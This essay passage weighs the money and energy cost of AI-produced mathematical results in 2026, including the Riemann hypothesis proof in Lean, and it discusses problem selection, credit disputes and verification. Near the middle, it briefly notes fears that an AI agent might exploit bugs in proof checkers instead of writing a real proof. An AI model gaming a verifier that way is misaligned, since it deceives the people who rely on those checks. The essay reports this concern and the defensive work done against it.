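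Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars". The company had started the model on several of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and it is unclear whether the figure includes work on the other problems. At $50 an hour, 880,000 hours of human work would cost $44 million, but an hour of an agent's time does not necessarily achieve as much as an hour of a mathematician's.

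The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, concerns a function that controls how the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had produced with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Grey Enlightenment (2026) points out in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing he used.

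The minimum cost can be estimated from the length of the finished proof, which is about 255 million tokens if a line of Lean takes 15 tokens. CloudZero gives the price of output from GPT-6 Astra as $50 per million tokens, the same as for Claude Fable 5.1, so writing the proof out once would cost about $12,750. The search that led to it must have cost more, perhaps thousands of times more, but there are no public figures from which to calculate it. The total should also include Alpöge's time. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, the proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance.

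| Case | Attempted | Solved | Cost per success, with failures | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 | About $11,800 at $300 per attempt | A specialised prover that helps the model, about $60 per problem |
| OpenAI, August | Not disclosed | 10 | Unknown; $200 without failures | Failed attempts and human work on the papers |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | 372 | $1,100 to $10,800 | Extra computing for the hardest results |
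| Bloom's list, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | About $10,000 | Choosing and formalising the problems |
| Bloom's list, all attempts | 68 | 5 | Over $44,000 | The same |
| Navier–Stokes | Several Millennium problems | 1 | Millions of dollars | Possibly the work on the other problems |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1 | 1 | Undisclosed | Computing and months of expert guidance |

The cost of developing the models is not listed separately in any of these prices. The companies may recover part of it through their token prices, but how much is unknown.

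### The energy in a proof

OpenAI has not published how much energy the October results took, but it can be estimated using a figure from Oviedo and colleagues. They estimate that a large model uses 3.91 watt-hours, including data-centre overheads, to produce a 5,000-token answer.

1. Dividing 3.91 watt-hours by 5,000 gives about 0.78 watt-hours per thousand tokens.
2. An attempt that uses 1 to 20 million tokens takes 0.8 to 16 kilowatt-hours (kWh).
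3. OpenAI made about 4,000 attempts for 372 results, or 10.75 attempts per result. If they all used the same amount of energy, each result took 8 to 170 kWh.
4. Counting only the full solutions, there were about 17 attempts for each, which took 13 to 270 kWh.

A human body running at 100 watts uses about 880 kWh in a year. The energy used for one October result, including failures, is what a mathematician's body uses in three and a half days to ten weeks. For a full solution, the range is five and a half days to 16 weeks.

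The number of tokens alone makes this estimate uncertain by a factor of 20, and the energy per token is almost as uncertain. OpenAI's model may be larger than those that Oviedo and colleagues studied, and so use more energy per token. But Zeke Hausfather's logs from Claude Code work out to only 0.05 watt-hours per thousand tokens, because most of those tokens were earlier work that the agent reread, which takes little energy. Failed attempts may also use more energy than successful ones. In the benchmark run on Bloom's list, successful attempts stopped as soon as they produced a proof, while failed ones continued until the budget ran out.

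Developing the model also takes energy. The estimate of 1,240 gigawatt-hours for Grok 4, spread over a year of ChatGPT's requests, came to about 1.4 watt-hours per request. If a typical request produces 300 tokens, that is 4.7 watt-hours per thousand tokens, six times the energy needed to run the model. This adds 50 to 1,000 kilowatt-hours to an October result when its share of failed attempts is included.

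Human checking adds much less energy use. Suppose three referees each work 40 hours on a result, and each uses 100 watts for their body and 50 for their laptop. Together they use 18 kWh. At $50 an hour, their time would cost $6,000, so checking can be a small part of the energy used and still more than half of the money spent.

The energy that went into the existing literature is harder to account for. For the tests on Bloom's list, Epoch AI gave the models an offline library of 476,000 papers in pure mathematics. If each paper took one mathematician a year, producing the library took about 420 gigawatt-hours of food energy, more than the final training run of Grok 4 used. Dividing all of it among the 372 October results would add 1.1 million kWh to each. But human mathematicians use the same papers, so this energy should be counted for both the models and the humans or for neither.

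| Energy per October result | kWh |
|---|---|
| Running the model on the solved problem | 0.8 to 16 |
| Running the model, with failed attempts | 8 to 170 |
| Share of development, spread over a year of ChatGPT's use | 50 to 1,000 |
| Three human checkers, 40 hours each | 18 |
| All development, charged to the 372 results alone | 3.3 million |
| All 476,000 papers, charged to the 372 results alone | 1.1 million |

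Including failed attempts, human checking and a share of the energy used to develop the model, each result takes roughly 75 to 1,200 kWh. Development accounts for about two thirds of the lower total and five sixths of the higher one. If the model had been used only to produce these results, development would account for almost all the energy, and each result would take as much as a mathematician's body uses in 3,800 years.

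The human figure should also include the years of preparation before a career. Spreading the food a person eats by age 20 over a 40-year career raises the figure from 880 kWh to about 1,300 kWh a year. On these assumptions, an AI result uses as much energy as a person does in three weeks to eleven months. Some of the October problems would surely have taken a person longer than that, but others might not have. The energy comparison therefore favours AI much less clearly than the money comparison does.

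It is also little help in judging whether using AI saves energy, because 2,000 hours of hard thought add only about 2 kWh to what a mathematician's body uses anyway.

### How the problems were chosen

Prices may be low because the problems were easy. AlphaProof Nexus also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), DeepMind selected these by starting with 2,649 conjectures and having a language model pick 500 that were interesting but not famous and looked like good candidates for automated proof. The 9% success rate applies to that selection, not to open conjectures in general.

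A problem can also be labeled "open" only because nobody has looked. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his website made them popular. One that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January had already appeared as an exercise in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

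A DeepMind study examined 700 Erdős conjectures and reported 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 in 700 is not a success rate, because the 13 include solutions that the system found in existing papers and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The system solved four open problems by itself.

Selection explains the results of early 2026 better than those of the autumn. Bloom fixed his list of 68 conjectures in August, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October. OpenAI's October release accounts for many of these. The Riemann hypothesis is an even clearer case, because Alpöge could not have chosen it for looking easy. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it the mathematical result that people had most often named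 in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

### What the systems inherited

Two of the August results depended on recent human work, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. OpenAI's paper on sphere packing used an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator but presented it as new. The result in group theory combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, but later corrected the claim.

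Miller calls the omission research misconduct. The complaint is about credit, but it also matters for cost, because the $200 per result pays only for the last part of the work. Yuen likewise says Astra's proof begins where his own paper stopped. The proof overcomes the limits of his method with techniques that specialists in other fields probably already knew.

People supplied problem lists and code libraries as well as theorems. By August 2025, Bloom had catalogued nearly 1,000 Erdős problems, and a community of volunteers discussed them in the comments, according to Quanta Magazine. Lean proofs also rely on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and known theorems. Without it, a model would have to build the foundations of each subject before it could state the problem.

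Human mathematicians also build on other people's work, and a new combination of old ideas can be a major discovery. So the fact that these AI systems relied on earlier human work doesn't show that they added little to it.

### From a checked proof to an understood one

Lean makes proofs easy to check, but someone still has to make sure the statement being checked is the right one. When Moalla and colleagues ran their program on formal versions of open and famous problems, it returned a disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman had proved two decades earlier. The person who translated the conjecture into Lean had left out one of its conditions, so the program had found a short, valid disproof of the wrong statement.

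OpenAI's October release had similar risks. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote about the release four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

When a result has no Lean proof, people have to read the argument. In the second round of First Proof, a test that uses unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research, 30 referees reviewed 39 AI submissions, with two or three referees reading each one. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this work must be repeated for every new system.

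The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed no such reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers verified it in about a day. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement, and several separate checkers accepted every step.

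This speed depended on earlier human work. One checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof of its own correctness, and Joachim Breitner had only just finished it. In Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, he explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. He began the work during a summer of leave, partly because people feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. (He has not seen one do so without instructions.)

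Understanding the proof will take much longer. Alpöge published no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read 20 pages every working day would need 50 years, and their body would use 44,000 kWh in that time, at about 880 kWh a year. Writing out the finished Lean code once would take about 200 kWh, by the energy estimate used for the October results. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

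A short proof can leave the same gap. Yuen guessed that he might need only an afternoon to check the calculations in Astra's proof about quantum games, but he still wouldn't know why anyone would have tried that approach. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls the mathematician William Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. By that standard, a proof that no one has read is unfinished research, and its price covers only part of the work.

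But mathematicians have already understood and built on some AI proofs. One of the October results shows that the function in the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had not been able to rule them out. Experts had worked through that proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). OpenAI also lists five papers by mathematicians that build on its model's May disproof of another Erdős conjecture. The effort needed to understand an AI proof therefore varies, as does the cost of finding one.

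### Estimates from users in other sciences

Outside mathematics, costs are harder to compare because a computer usually can't check whether a discovery is correct. One substitute is to ask scientists how much work an AI system saved them. Users of Kosmos, a system that analyses data and reads papers for researchers, said one run was equivalent to six months of their own work.

This kind of estimate is weak evidence. Nobody did the six months of work, so the guess can't be checked. The users made their estimates after seeing the results, when it is easy to forget the dead ends they would have hit or the shortcuts they would have found. They may also have estimated the time needed to repeat everything the system did, rather than the time needed to do only the useful part. If a program reads 1,000 papers but a scientist would have picked out the 30 that mattered, the program hasn't saved the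 scientist the time it takes to read 1,000.

The value of a run also depends on how much of its output is true. If a report saves six months of work but contains a false conclusion that takes four months in the laboratory to detect, the net saving is two months. A stronger test would randomly assign similar questions to scientists with and without the system, have independent judges assess the answers without knowing their origin, and count all the hours worked, including time spent checking.

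### Two readings of the results

On one reading, the cost of a mathematical discovery has fallen far below the human level. The best evidence is Bloom's list, because he chose hard problems in advance, Epoch AI counted the failures, and Lean checked the answers. Each success cost about $10,000, which is less than many universities pay a mathematician in two months. The limit needed for a fixed set of problems has fallen elevenfold, which suggests that the price will keep falling. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence against the suspicion that AI can solve only problems people have neglected.

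The opposing view is that these prices cover only one stage of research. People chose the questions, wrote the earlier papers, built Mathlib and now have to work out what the proofs mean. The August results are the strongest support for this view, since they built on uncredited work and OpenAI did not disclose the failures. Bloom's list also supports it, since Astra failed on 63 of the 68 conjectures even after more than $220,000 of computing. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is the harder part in much of mathematics.

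The two readings differ mainly in what they count as a result. If a result is a correct answer to a question someone has already asked, AI is now cheaper than human research on many problems, though the margin is uncertain once development costs are included. A result could also mean a new idea that other mathematicians understand and can use, but nobody has measured what it costs either people or machines to produce one.

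Mowshowitz quotes a suggestion from the statistician Nate Silver for a more direct comparison, which is to give human mathematicians the same resources and strong incentives to concentrate on proofs. Mowshowitz doubts that extra money would achieve much in the short term, because good mathematicians are few, already work hard and take years to train. The experiment is also getting harder to run, because a control group of mathematicians who work without AI may soon be difficult to find. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April.
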